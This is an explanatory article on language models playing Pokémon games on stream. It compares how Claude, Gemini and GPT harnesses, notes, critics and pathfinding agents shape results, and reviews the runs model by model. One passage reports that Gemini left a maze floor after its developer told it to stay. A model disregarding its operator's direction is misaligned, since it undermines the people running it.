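# AI models playing Pokémon: how much of the result is the model and how much is the harness

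## The Pokémon streams and what a harness does

Since February 2025, several developers have let large language models play Pokémon games live on the streaming site Twitch. Viewers see the game next to the model's written reasoning, and a single attempt can last weeks or months. Three streams account for most of the results. David Hershey, who works at the AI company Anthropic, runs Claude Plays Pokémon with the company's Claude models. Joel Zhang, a developer not affiliated with Google, runs Gemini Plays Pokémon with Google's Gemini models. GPT Plays Pokémon uses models from OpenAI.

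A language model takes in text and images and produces text, so it cannot play a video game unaided. Each developer has therefore written a harness (also called a "scaffold"), which is software that gives the model the game state, carries out its choices and stores its notes. The harnesses differ a great deal, so it is hard to know how much of a result to credit to the model.

Hershey started his project as a sideline around June 2024. He took the idea partly from Twitch Plays Pokémon, a 2014 experiment in which 1.16 million people steered one game by typing commands into a chat. In an interview for Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* in April 2025, he said he wanted to see how Claude handles work "over a very long period of time". Programming a route through the game for Claude would only have tested whether it can follow instructions, and Anthropic already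 knew that it could. Anthropic presented the project publicly in *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), which announced a new feature in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An older model, Claude 3.0 Sonnet, had failed to leave the house where the story begins.

### The game and its obstacles

Most of the runs use Pokémon Red or Pokémon Blue, two nearly identical versions of a Game Boy game from the late 1990s. The player walks a boy through towns, caves and country routes, catches creatures called Pokémon, and fights turn-based battles with a team of up to six of them. The player earns a badge for defeating each of eight gym leaders. With all eight badges, the player can cross a last cave and fight the Elite Four, four strong trainers in a row, and then the Champion. A run counts as finished when the player beats the Champion and the game enters the winning team in its Hall of Fame. A person typically takes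 about 26 hours to finish.

The models have more trouble finding their way and working out what to do next than winning battles. Julian Bradshaw, who has followed the streams closely, judged in April 2025 that both Claude and Gemini were good at short, bounded tasks such as battles, but easily got lost or distracted between them (Bradshaw (2025), in *Is Gemini Now Better Than Claude at Pokemon*).

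Many of the game's next obstacles require hidden moves, which a Pokémon can also use outside battle. Cut removes the small trees that block some paths, Strength moves boulders, Surf crosses water and Flash lights up dark caves. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model of that name, divides getting a hidden move into four steps: obtain the item that teaches it, get a Pokémon that can learn it, put that Pokémon on the team, and teach it the move. For Cut, Gemini had to complete an errand aboard a ship, then catch a Bellsprout that could learn the move. For Flash, it had to catch ten Pokémon, then backtrack to find the character who gives out the item.

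Seven places come up again and again in accounts of the runs. The game does not force a strict order on all of them.

- Mt. Moon is a cave of several floors joined by ladders, between the first and second badges.
- The Team Rocket Hideout is a basement whose floor is covered in arrow tiles. Stepping on one sends the character sliding until something stops him.
- Erika's gym, the usual source of the fourth badge, stands behind a small tree. The player has to recognise the tree as one that Cut removes.
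- Silph Co. is an office tower with many floors and locked doors. The Card Key that opens them lies on the ground in an out-of-the-way spot.
- The Safari Zone charges 500 units of game money for entry and throws the player out after 500 paces. Surf is inside, and so is the object that the player trades for Strength. A player who fails too often can run out of money.
- Cinnabar Mansion is a ruin in which switches open some barriers and close others. The key to the island's gym is somewhere inside.
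- Victory Road is the last cave. The player must push boulders onto floor switches, as in the puzzle game Sokoban, and a wrong push can mean starting the puzzle again.

These places are also hard for systems that aren't language models. *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that learned by trial and error to play an opening stretch of the game. It leaves cutting trees and solving puzzles, both expected to be significant hurdles, for later work.

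### One turn of the loop

Suppose the character is crossing a cave towards the tile at coordinates (24, 24) when a wild Zubat, a bat-like Pokémon, attacks. The harness pauses the game and takes a screenshot. It also reads game-state data from the game's memory (RAM), such as the character's position, the team's health and which tiles he can walk on. Hershey has published a stripped-down version of his code. *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* quotes its instructions, which describe sending Claude both a screenshot and a reading of the memory.

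The harness adds these to the standing instructions, the model's stored notes and a record of recent turns, and sends everything to the model. The model replies with some reasoning, in this case that it should flee to save its resources (an example Engadget gives from the stream). The reply also contains a tool call, a request in a fixed format for the harness to do something, such as press certain buttons, walk to a given tile or change a note. The harness passes the button presses to an emulator, a program that imitates the Game Boy, then takes a new screenshot and repeats the cycle.

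The model gets no visual or sound input between screenshots, such as the character walking or the bump when he hits a tree, so it has to infer from each new screenshot whether its last action worked. Models read pixel art badly and often get this wrong, which is why Hershey gave Claude access to the game's memory. According to Bradshaw (2025), models from all three companies struggled to leave the bedroom where the game starts when they had a bare-bones harness.

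One turn of this loop is a step. The harness calls the model once per step, and the model may send one or more button presses, each a single input to the emulator, so the number of steps can differ greatly from the number of presses. A commenter on the post *A Year Late Claude Finally Beats Pokemon* (2026) points out that Claude Opus 4.7 could queue longer sequences of buttons in a single step than earlier models could. It used fewer steps than its predecessor, but the commenter suspects that it pressed more buttons to cover the same ground. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*, from August 2025, treats GPT-5's 6,470 steps as paces that the character walked, but they are almost certainly turns of the loop.

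### Why a long run depends on notes

A model can process only a limited amount of text and images at once, called its context window. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's window was 200,000 tokens, where a token is a fragment of text a little shorter than the average word. If each step adds 1,000 tokens of screenshot, game-state data and reasoning, which is a rough guess, the window fills after 200 steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's published run took about 35,000 steps, which would produce about 35 million tokens, enough to fill the window 175 times.

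So the harness has to discard older messages, usually by replacing them with a short summary of recent play that the model writes. Zhang's harness for Pokémon Blue did this every 100 turns, and every 1,000 turns it condensed the accumulated summaries again. A detail from the first day, such as the position of a locked door, is useful in the third week only if it survives every rewrite. It is safer for the model to record the detail in its notes, which are files outside the context window that it can read later.

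A larger context window might not solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts more than a million tokens, but the *Gemini 2.5* paper reports that once the context grew well past 100,000 tokens, the model tended to repeat actions from its history instead of forming new plans. The paper calls this observation anecdotal.

Notes are also risky, because the model later acts on whatever it has written. In one run, Claude let all its Pokémon faint on purpose, which returned the player to a healing centre outside Mt. Moon. It then wrongly concluded that it had made it through the cave, and deleted its notes on the place. This was a failure of long-run coherence, the ability to keep goals, beliefs and plans consistent and useful over thousands of steps. Gemini succeeded at this in one run when it lost to the second gym leader, spent more than 24 hours training two suitable Pokémon and won the rematch.

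A harness can supply some of a model's coherence. Zhang's harness includes a critic, a second instance of Gemini that reviews the player model's recent steps every 25 turns and points out errors. Navigation tools help less directly. A commenter under Bradshaw's 2025 post observed that a model that spends all day in a maze has forgotten its plan by the time it gets out. A tool that crosses the maze in a turn or two prevents much of that forgetting.

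### Five ways in which harnesses differ

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026), the write-up of a research competition built on Pokémon, provides the most useful vocabulary for comparing these systems. It describes a system by five components, written (S, T, M, F, Φ).

- State representation (S) is what the model receives about the game. Claude's harness sent the picture with the character's location, the walkable tiles and the team's condition. Gemini's added the positions of objects and the properties of individual tiles. Zhang's harness also kept a minimap, a map of explored tiles that it built up and passed to the model as text.
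- Tools (T) are the actions a model can request. Claude had a navigator, which moves the character to chosen coordinates by ordinary code, though only to tiles on the current screen. Gemini had a pathfinding agent, a second instance of the model with instructions to work out a route by reasoning, and it could plan across a whole map.
- Memory (M) covers the notes and the summaries. GPT's harness had a notepad and a separate tracker for goals.
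- Feedback (F) is how the system finds out that an action or a plan has failed. In the simplest design the model just sees the next screenshot. A critic is a more elaborate form.
- Fine-tuning (Φ) is extra training on the task itself. Karten and colleagues list none for any of the three streams. The contrast is with a small neural network that, as Bradshaw mentions, beat Pokémon Red in February 2025 after reinforcement learning on the game, in other words practice with rewards for progress.

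The scheme is sound, but some of its entries should be read with care. Karten and colleagues say the streams gave the model no explicit way to evaluate its own decisions, unlike their own system, which has a critic. But Zhang's harness had a critic by mid-2025, and Hershey's had one at one time. Karten and colleagues also credit Gemini with making its own tools, while *Gemini 2.5* describes tool-making as a plan for future runs. Harnesses change from month to month, so a description of one should include a date.

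Harnesses also vary more than the three streams suggest. Claude Fable 5 later played from screenshots alone. At the other extreme, Jev, a decision model rather than a language model, only had to pick from a list of choices, according to *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026).

### When a difference belongs to the model

The streams are best thought of as natural experiments, in which the comparison arises from events that nobody arranged for the purpose, as when Anthropic releases a new model and Hershey restarts the game with it. Such comparisons can be informative, but because nobody keeps everything else the same, as a researcher would in an ordinary experiment, they are open to confounders. A confounder here is anything besides the model that differs between two runs and could explain the difference in results.

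In April 2025, Gemini was nearly twice as far into the game as Claude after about a third as many actions. But Gemini also had the minimap and more detailed labels, and Zhang was still changing the harness during the run. He did not claim that Gemini had won, and on the information page of his stream, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), he asks readers not to treat it as a benchmark because the two models "have different tools and receive different information".

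To credit a gap between two runs to the model, one would want both runs to start from the same point in the same game, with the same prompts, game-state data, tools, memory limits, critic and number of button presses allowed per step. The developer should also either leave both runs alone or help both in the same way. Some comparisons come close. *Gemini 2.5* includes runs of different Gemini models in one harness with the same first Pokémon, and *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* reports a race that Zhang set up between two models in his harness. Even then, the result applies only to those models in that harness, because a different set of tools might suit the losing model better.

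Luck also affects the results, even with a fixed harness. Gemini once failed the Safari Zone because its bag happened to be full and it could not pick up an item it needed. Claude's time in Mt. Moon varied widely between attempts. Bradshaw (2025) thought a rigorous test would need at least ten full playthroughs per model, which might take a year, and by then there would be new models. Most entries in the table below are based on a single run.

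Followers of the Claude stream have a partial answer to the problem of unequal help. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow Up* argues that the stream is the best test of progress in the underlying models because similar projects give their models significantly more assistance. This is a reason to prefer a thin harness, but a thin harness can still change, and Hershey's has changed fairly often.

The main runs are these. Crystal and Emerald are later games in the series, and FireRed is a remake of Red.

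| Date | Model | Game | Finished? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red | No | Anthropic |
| March to May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | Yes | *Gemini 2.5* |
| From 22 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | Yes | *Gemini 2.5* |
| By August 2025 | o3 | Red | Yes | TechRadar |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Red | Yes | TechRadar |
| By early 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | Crystal | Yes | Karten and colleagues |
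| By early 2026 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash | Crystal and Emerald, between them | Yes | Karten and colleagues |
| Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Red | No | *A Year Late Claude Finally Beats Pokemon* |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Red | No | *A Year Late Claude Finally Beats Pokemon* |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | Yes | *A Year Late Claude Finally Beats Pokemon* |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | Yes | *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* |
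| September 2026 | Jev | Red | Yes | Downing |

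## Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Pokémon Red: five models stopped at the same stage

Claude's stream is the closest of the three to a repeated test. Hershey runs it alone, always uses Pokémon Red, and starts again when Anthropic releases a new model. In 2025, five models in a row, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the autumn, got stuck at the same stage.

### The early models and Anthropic's chart

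Hershey helps Anthropic's customers use its models. By mid-2024 many of those customers were building agents, programs in which a model works through a long task by itself, and he wanted one of his own to practise on. A colleague had already tried connecting Claude to Pokémon. Hershey said in MLOps Community's podcast interview *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025) that he took up the idea because it sounded like the most fun. He tried some published designs, including Voyager, a Minecraft agent, and then wrote his own.

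Claude 3.0 Sonnet never got out of the house. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, got out but then wandered about. An upgraded version that October obtained its first Pokémon and got a little further. Hershey considered streaming that version but decided that viewers would see little in a 12-hour experiment. These models also took poor notes. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* summarises an Anthropic post reporting that, after 14,000 steps, 3.5 Sonnet had written 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town.

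Failing to leave the house is an understandable mistake, because the exit is just a patch of carpet at the edge of the room, and the player has to stand on it and press down. A commenter under *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, a post from March 2025, remembered getting stuck in the first room at eight or nine for this reason. The later remake, FireRed, has a rug that sticks out a bit.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet got much further. In the chart that Anthropic published with the model, it beats three gym leaders, while the older models' lines flatten near the start. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* puts the run's 35,000 steps at roughly 140 hours, judging by the pace of the stream, or more than five times the 26 hours usually given for a person. (The 26 hours come from a website where players enter their own times, and several commenters suspect that a typical player needs longer.)

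Anthropic credited the result to extended thinking and training for agent tasks, and especially to the model's willingness to try several strategies and question its assumptions. Hershey gave Engadget a similar explanation, but added that the model could still act on a wrong guess for hours. The chart doesn't show how much each of the two causes contributed, because 3.7 Sonnet had both. The harness may also have contributed, since Hershey had been revising it since June 2024 and Anthropic did not state whether every model in the chart played with the same version. Still, a revision is unlikely to explain a jump from the opening towns to the third badge. Hershey told MLOps Community that his most common change for a new model was to delete instructions he had added to stop an older model's mistakes, and that the new model played better without these "band aids".

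### What the harness gave Claude

The technical walk-through *Claude Plays Pokemon* has the best description of the harness as first streamed. Claude had three tools, for pressing buttons, moving the character and editing the notes.

After each action, Claude received a screenshot with an overlay marking the tiles that the character could walk on. Claude's own coding agent wrote much of the project's code, including this overlay. The game-state data listed the character's location, money, badges and items, along with the team's health and each Pokémon's level and moves. Claude therefore never had to read its team's condition off the screen, but it did have to identify the objects in the picture itself. The overlay presumably marked a small tree that Cut removes as a tile the character could not enter, just like a wall.

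The button tool accepted a list of presses, such as "up, up, right", which could include pauses. For longer walks Claude used the navigator, which took the shortest path over walkable tiles or returned an error message if there was none. Hershey added this tool because Claude was bad at judging how far the character was from its destination. He called the navigator the only real simplification he had made, which seems to slightly understate the help Claude got from information in the game's memory. Claude had to plan any route beyond the current screen, about ten tiles by nine, from its notes and whatever it remembered of earlier screens.

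Every prompt included the notes, which had sections for current status, progress, objectives and inventory. Claude could add, change or delete entries. The rest of its memory was short-lived, because the harness replaced the conversation with a summary after every 30 steps or so. Claude took 16,884 steps in its first three days on the stream, enough for about 560 summaries. Hershey said he was not sure this was the best way to manage memory.

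After each summary, the critic checked the notes for contradictions, outdated entries and gaps, and gave Claude feedback. This was difficult because many of the errors came from Claude misreading the screen. In one set of notes from Cerulean City, Claude recorded that the character was standing at the entrance to the Pokémon Center, where players heal their teams, but he was in front of an ordinary house. Claude discovered the mistake a few steps later, when it tried to go in and nothing happened.

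Finally, Claude received a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, at every step. Anthropic described it as mostly tips on using the tools, plus a few reminders, such as that Claude should use its notes and not trust its own knowledge of the game. The stream did not show the full text.

Hershey kept the harness simple because he wanted to learn what Claude was good and bad at with only basic tools. He has said that he tried not to "hyper engineer" the harness, and that building a better program around Claude to beat the game would be trivial. He told Engadget that one approach is to give a model a game with no preparation or guidance, and that he aimed "to be as close to that side as possible".

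### Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the stream

When the stream began, Hershey told The Information that he doubted 3.7 Sonnet would finish the game. He expected it to struggle in the Safari Zone, which limits the number of steps a player can take, because it had been poor at finding efficient routes in Mt. Moon. The model never reached the Safari Zone.

The first public run was more or less a test. By the end, Claude's notes were mostly false statements about its progress, and it kept searching the southern wall of Cerulean City for a way out. In the second run, Claude took 78 hours to get through Mt. Moon. It had wrongly concluded that the way to Cerulean City was on the near side of the cave, so whenever it wandered inside and made progress, it let its team faint to get back out. Viewers credited the critic with ending this by pointing out that Claude was in a loop. Claude then won its second badge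 but didn't realise it needed to talk to a character called Bill. It circled the same buildings and complained that the game might be broken, and the run ended at 35,000 steps.

Anthropic's own test had reached three badges in about the same number of steps. The two runs used the same model and a very similar harness, so a difference of one badge could easily be luck. More time did not help much, as one later public run of 3.7 Sonnet still had three badges after more than 200,000 steps.

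Observers disagreed about the cause. Hershey stressed Claude's poor vision. He told Ars Technica, in an interview quoted in Futurism's *Gotta Botch It All*, that Claude would try to walk into walls "all the time", and he thought it might do better in a game with more realistic graphics. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* gives more weight to executive function, meaning the ability to set priorities, hold several goals at once and notice when a plan has failed. For instance, Claude could train its team or travel, but could not sensibly do both on the way to the next town. The post quotes a regular viewer who thought Claude would be ten times further along if a person gave it guidance once an hour.

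After the second run, Hershey gave Claude a new notes system with separate short-term and long-term files. The same viewer thought this helped Claude find its way. Even with this system, Claude still misjudged where it was in the third run, and deleted its notes on Mt. Moon because it wrongly believed it had got through.

### Four more models, no further progress

Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, followed by Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Opus is Anthropic's larger and more expensive line of models. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* reports that all four models got stuck at the same part of the story as 3.7 Sonnet, though they reached it faster. The speed-up is a stream follower's observation, not a controlled measurement. When Opus 4 launched, Hershey told a reporter that the model had won the same three badges as 3.7 Sonnet. One streamed run of Opus 4 later passed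 380 hours and 54,000 steps without winning a fourth.

| Model | Furthest point in Pokémon Red | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.0 Sonnet | The house where the game starts | Anthropic |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Outside the house | MLOps Community |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | First Pokémon and slightly beyond | MLOps Community |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Three badges | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 | The same stage, reached faster | *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* |

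The five models got stuck at two places, Erika's gym and the Team Rocket Hideout. None of them reached the Lift Key, which operates the hideout's elevator. The player can tackle the two places in either order, so a model that failed at one could still have made progress at the other, but both depend on vision. At the gym, Claude has to spot the small tree, and in the hideout it has to tell arrow tiles from boxes and floor and see which way each arrow points. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* describes the models of early 2025 as close to blind in the game, unable to consistently recognise doors, buildings, trees or people.

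### The "Navigation Guide"

At the same time, Anthropic was using Pokémon to advertise progress. Its May 2025 announcement, *Claude 4*, stated that Opus 4 "dramatically outperforms all previous models on memory capabilities". As an example, it showed a "Navigation Guide" that Opus 4 had written while playing. *Anthropic debuts new Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus models* quotes some of the guide's advice: "If stuck, try OPPOSITE approach" and "Change Y-coordinate when horizontal movement fails."

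In Anthropic's talk on the new models, *Taking Claude to the Next Level*, a product manager compared Opus 4 with earlier models, which would decide to train their Pokémon, then lose track of the plan and start something else before the team had improved. Opus 4 kept a count in its notes, which had reached 64 battles, or about 12 hours of play. At the pace of its streamed run, 12 hours is around 1,700 steps. If the harness still summarised every 30 steps, Opus 4 had kept to the plan through more than 50 rewrites of its short-term memory. This is a real gain in long-run coherence, and it addresses one of the faults viewers had found in 3.7 Sonnet.

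9to5Mac reported another Anthropic figure, that Opus 4 could play for 24 hours, compared with 45 minutes for the previous version. The 45 minutes may be how long the model stuck to one plan. It cannot be the longest the model could keep pressing buttons, because 3.7 Sonnet had already played on Twitch for days at a time.

The announcement did not include a new version of February's chart, and some followers of the stream took this as a sign that there was no progress to show. They were right about the badges, but the claim about memory could still be true. Notes can only preserve what a model has already seen or worked out. They work well for training Pokémon, because the harness reports every Pokémon's level as text and Claude only has to keep count. But nothing in the game-state data would have shown Claude that the tree was the way into the gym. If Claude mistakes the tree for part of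 a wall, it will carefully note that it checked this side and found no entrance, and will then trust that note. The Navigation Guide's advice helps when Claude bumps into things, but it cannot help Claude recognize the tree.

Better notes help a model with places it can already get through. Once Claude has found a route and written it down properly, it can follow the route again instead of searching for it. A model with better memory and the same vision should therefore reach the same obstacles sooner and then stop, which is what viewers saw.

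Hershey told viewers in the stream's chat that Opus 4 became more distressed when it could not solve a problem, because it kept track of things well enough to know that it had already spent 100 steps on it. He had to put more effort into convincing it that nothing was wrong.

Some of the improvement in note-taking may also be due to the harness. Hershey replaced the notes system again for Opus 4's public run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could create as many files as it liked, usually to its detriment, whereas the harness created a single file for Opus 4, which Hershey considered much better. The public run therefore didn't quite test the ability Anthropic had advertised, which was creating and maintaining its own memory files.

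### A fairly constant harness and a blunt measure

*Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* describes the harness as "consistently simple" and says Hershey did nothing substantial to help Claude past the two obstacles. That is broadly right. No other series covers as many generations of one company's models in one game with so little added help.

However, the harness also changed. Besides the notes, Hershey changed the prompts, and a commenter on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* lists several supports that were later removed: the critic, hints for understanding the picture, general advice on playing, and limits on notes and button presses meant to prevent mistakes. The commenter concludes that nobody knows for certain how the older models would do in the newer harness.

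These harness changes matter less here than they would if one model had suddenly won three more badges. A new notes system would then have been an obvious alternative explanation. To explain the lack of progress, the harness changes would have had to cancel out the gains of four different models, each time at the same place. It is more plausible that neither the new models nor the new notes did enough to get past whatever was blocking them.

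The harness may have been part of what blocked the models. According to Hershey's list of changes for the next model, Opus 4.5, which Levine quotes, the navigator could previously walk the character onto an arrow tile without the model having any way to know. The failures in the Team Rocket Hideout are therefore weaker evidence about the models than those at Erika's gym, where the tree was clearly visible.

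The bigger weakness of the series is that it measures progress by badges, and a badge count shows only the first obstacle a model could not get past in the time it had. Improvement on anything before that obstacle shows up only as speed, and improvement on later parts of the game, such as the puzzles in Silph Co. or the last battles, does not show up at all. Hershey saw this problem as early as April 2025, when he told Engadget that "a small, tiny set of skills" might be all that Claude lacked to beat the game.

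The five runs are good evidence that Claude's ability to make sense of small, crude graphics did not improve enough in those months to get it past the tree. They give little reason to think Claude made no progress at planning or remembering, and the 64 training battles suggest that it did. Testers could separate these abilities without much work, because an emulator can save a game and reload it at any point. They could start each model just beyond Erika's gym and the hideout, with the same team and notes, and compare how far it gets.

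## Gemini 2.5 Pro in Pokémon Blue: one run with a changing harness, one with a fixed harness

Gemini 2.5 Pro got past both places where the Claude models had stopped, and it finished Pokémon Blue twice between March and June 2025. Joel Zhang was still writing the harness during the first run, which took 813 hours, from 28 March to 2 May. He then finalized the harness and started a second run on 22 May with a newer version of the model. That run took 406.5 hours, half as long as the first.

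According to *Gemini 2.5*, Zhang meant the first run to show a harness being developed live. He especially wanted to find out how much of the screen he had to turn into text before Gemini could play the whole game. In *Continual Harness* (2026), which looks back on the project, Karten, Zhang and colleagues describe a loop in which a person reads the record of play, works out why the model failed and rewrites the harness. The harness started as little more than screenshots and buttons and grew into several cooperating instances of Gemini, with many parts added because Gemini had failed at something on stream.

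### Text instead of pictures

At each step Gemini received a screenshot, over which Zhang had drawn a grid to help it judge positions. He had also installed a fan-made patch that redraws Blue in the style of the next generation of Pokémon games. Gemini still could not make much use of the Game Boy's pixels, although it scored very well on tests with real-world images. So the harness read what Gemini needed from the game's memory and passed it on as text. It labelled every tile by type, such as ground, water, grass, arrow tile or an obstacle that Cut removes, and also labelled doors, ladders and other exits. It would therefore have labelled the small tree outside Erika's gym, where five Claude models in a row got stuck, even if Gemini could not see the tree in the screenshot.

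For one stretch of the game, Zhang removed the game image from Gemini's input, and Gemini played roughly as well as before. *Gemini 2.5* gives no numbers for this test, but it is one of the few cases in which Zhang changed one part of the harness and apparently nothing else. If the result holds for the rest of the game, the two runs are evidence about how well Gemini reasons over a text description of Pokémon, but almost no evidence about its vision.

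The minimap addressed a different weakness. Zhang argues on his information page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, that people build a map in their heads as they play, which language models could not yet do by themselves. The harness used ordinary code to build the map for Gemini, recording the coordinates and type of each tile the character had explored and counting his visits to it. Unexplored tiles stayed blank.

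Zhang gave Gemini a standing instruction to explore, so the blank areas on the map also gave it somewhere to go. After the first win he left the game running, and Gemini got lost in Mt. Moon, possibly because it had already explored the cave and the map had no blank areas left for it to head toward.

### Memory without a notebook

Gemini's memory was simpler than Claude's. The regular summaries were mainly meant to reduce the number of tokens Zhang had to send. Gemini also kept a list of goals. Three were ranked primary, secondary and tertiary, and the rest covered contingency plans, preparation, exploration and team composition.

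Gemini had no files for notes. In June 2025, Zhang's page still listed letting Gemini "write down notes for important stuff" as an idea for the future. Gemini could therefore carry a fact from the first week to the third only through the summaries, the goals or, for the layout of a place, the minimap. Gemini wrote the summaries and goals itself and could get them wrong, but it had no part in writing the minimap and so could not corrupt it. One of the minimap's biggest benefits may be that it gave Gemini a correct record of where it had been, however confused Gemini became about its plans.

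The critic, which Zhang named Guidance Gemini, was meant to catch mistakes in the rest of the system. At each review, it checked the last 100 actions, partly for hallucinations, which are statements the model makes without any basis. With a review every 25 steps, the second run would have had nearly 1,500 reviews.

Guidance Gemini also wrote a "Walkthrough" of what to do next, based on its training. Zhang warns that this walkthrough was often wrong or incomplete. Zhang had considered giving the model a real one but decided that would be unfair.

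### The pathfinding agent and the boulder agent

The Team Rocket Hideout led Zhang to a new tool. On its third basement floor, an item and the correct staircase lie to the south and look easy to reach, but the only route is a long detour over the arrow tiles. *Gemini 2.5* calls this kind of layout a "topological trap". Two other examples in the paper are a maze on Route 13, where the only correct passage runs along the top, and a puzzle in Victory Road, where the player has to push a boulder across the whole floor and ignore nearer exits.

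Gemini became so confused in the hideout that Zhang told it to stay on the floor and solve the maze. It left anyway, as Bradshaw recounts in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, the April 2025 post on the two streams. On 14 April, Zhang gave Gemini the pathfinding agent, and Gemini solved the maze.

The agent was Gemini 2.5 Pro, so no code calculated the route. It was prompted to simulate a search algorithm and then check the path against the map. Zhang's stream described the algorithm as breadth-first search, which looks at every tile one move away, then every tile two moves away, and so on until it reaches the destination. According to his later information page, the agent could choose any method. A commenter under Bradshaw's post says Gemini could not use the agent to enter unexplored tiles.

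The pathfinding agent, a second copy of the model, solved the hideout maze in one attempt, though the main model had failed to solve it. This is probably because they had different tasks. The main model decides on a few moves at a time, and in a topological trap each decision to go towards the staircase looks sensible. The pathfinding agent has to produce the whole route, so it finds out during its reasoning that the direct way is blocked. Its paths were often up to 50 actions long, and in an extreme case 150, and finding them often took more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning.

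The model still had to be good enough to use this arrangement. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and faster model, could not find similarly long paths and often missed simpler ones. The result therefore depended on both the harness, which supplied the right question and an accurate map, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which found the paths.

Zhang added the boulder agent near the end of the first run. Gemini had already solved two of the four puzzles in Victory Road but was making slow progress on the third and fourth. The agent's prompt explained how boulders move and how to check a solution, and Gemini then solved some puzzles on the first attempt. Zhang describes the benefit as greater reliability, since Gemini could occasionally solve the puzzles without it. The agent probably saved a lot of time but did not give Gemini an entirely new ability.

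*Continual Harness* (Karten et al.) calls the two agents "hand-authored", which is true in the sense that Zhang noticed the need for them and decided what each should do. But Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the text of their prompts.

### Zhang's interventions

Some viewers accused Zhang of cheating because he changed things during the first run. He replied that he was improving Gemini's general reasoning and decision-making, and that Hershey had refined Claude's harness in the same way before his stream began. Besides the two agents, his known interventions were these:

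- He told Gemini that it had to talk to a Team Rocket member twice to get the Lift Key. Zhang attributes this requirement to a bug in the game, which the developers fixed in Pokémon Yellow.
- He told it to stay on the hideout's third basement floor, without success.
- He edited the prompt to discourage Gemini from planning routes between floors, because it had started to imagine connections that did not exist.
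- He gave it more game-state data than it had at the start.
- He kept adding advice to the prompt. Some of it was quite detailed, such as a reminder to use Surf when a long route crosses water.

Zhang counts the hint about the Lift Key as the only specific one. The order to stay on one floor was arguably another, but Gemini ignored it. The Lift Key hint probably mattered, because a player who has beaten the man holding the key has little reason to talk to him again. But one hint cannot account for a win that took 813 hours.

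Zhang's attention may have helped Gemini more than any hint did. For five weeks, Zhang, who knew the game, watched for signs that Gemini was stuck and worked out why. Noticing that a plan has failed is a large part of staying coherent over a long run, and in the first run Zhang did some of this for Gemini.

The second run removed this help. Zhang promised to intervene only if a limitation of the system made it impossible for Gemini to continue, in which case he would improve the harness and restart the run. He warned that it might take weeks to be sure of this. He did restart once, but only because viewers asked him to. The first attempt had begun on 17 May, and when Hershey relaunched the Claude stream with a Claude 4 model on 22 May, they wanted to watch the two side by side.

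### Repetition, false beliefs and "panic"

Even with the finished harness, Gemini made many mistakes. *Gemini 2.5* describes three patterns, though it does not measure how often each occurred.

The first is the tendency to repeat old actions once the context had grown well past 100,000 tokens. The paper distinguishes finding a fact in a long context, which Gemini does very well, from using a long context to make new plans. But context length may not be the whole explanation. A model that has been stuck for hours has a history full of failed attempts at the same thing, and it could be copying them because they are nearly all it sees. Zhang would have had to compare long histories of successful play with long histories of failure to tell the two causes apart. A later run suggests that being stuck matters. Karten and colleagues report that Gemini mostly invented new tools within the first 50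 to 200 steps of meeting an obstacle, and that after 500 steps it stopped and went back to repeating itself.

Gemini could also escape from a long stall with a new idea. On Cycling Road, a slope pushes the character south whenever nothing blocks him, and two of its tiles are open only to the north. A person can leave them by pressing buttons quickly, but Zhang's harness put a delay between presses, so Gemini was trapped. It spent four hours trying to walk out, dig out and use an escape item before it tried Fly, a hidden move that carries the player to any town he has visited. The paper points out that this situation cannot arise in the normal game, so the solution cannot have been in Gemini's training data. The data surely included what Fly does, but Gemini had to work out by itself that the move would help here.

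Gemini's false beliefs sometimes came from its knowledge of other Pokémon games. In Red and Blue, a thirsty guard lets the player pass in return for a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, he wants Tea, an item that does not exist in the original games. Gemini spent many hours looking for the Tea or trying to give it to the guard.

Such a belief is hard to remove once Gemini has written it into its goals and summaries. Each new summary repeats it, so different parts of the context seem to confirm one another. The paper calls this "context poisoning". In one example, Gemini decided to walk in and out of a house, hoping that a guard elsewhere would move. It also sometimes let its whole team faint to get back to a Pokémon Center, as Claude had done in Mt. Moon, though this costs half the player's money.

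The critic, Guidance Gemini, did not reliably help, and the paper lists it as a source of some of these fixations. It received the same context and had the same training data about FireRed, so it was likely to repeat the error it was supposed to correct.

For the second run, Zhang instead prompted Gemini to act as someone completely new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events, item locations and where to find each Pokémon. Gemini then avoided several of the earlier hallucinations. According to the paper, the instruction may also have kept Gemini from using some helpful knowledge at critical points.

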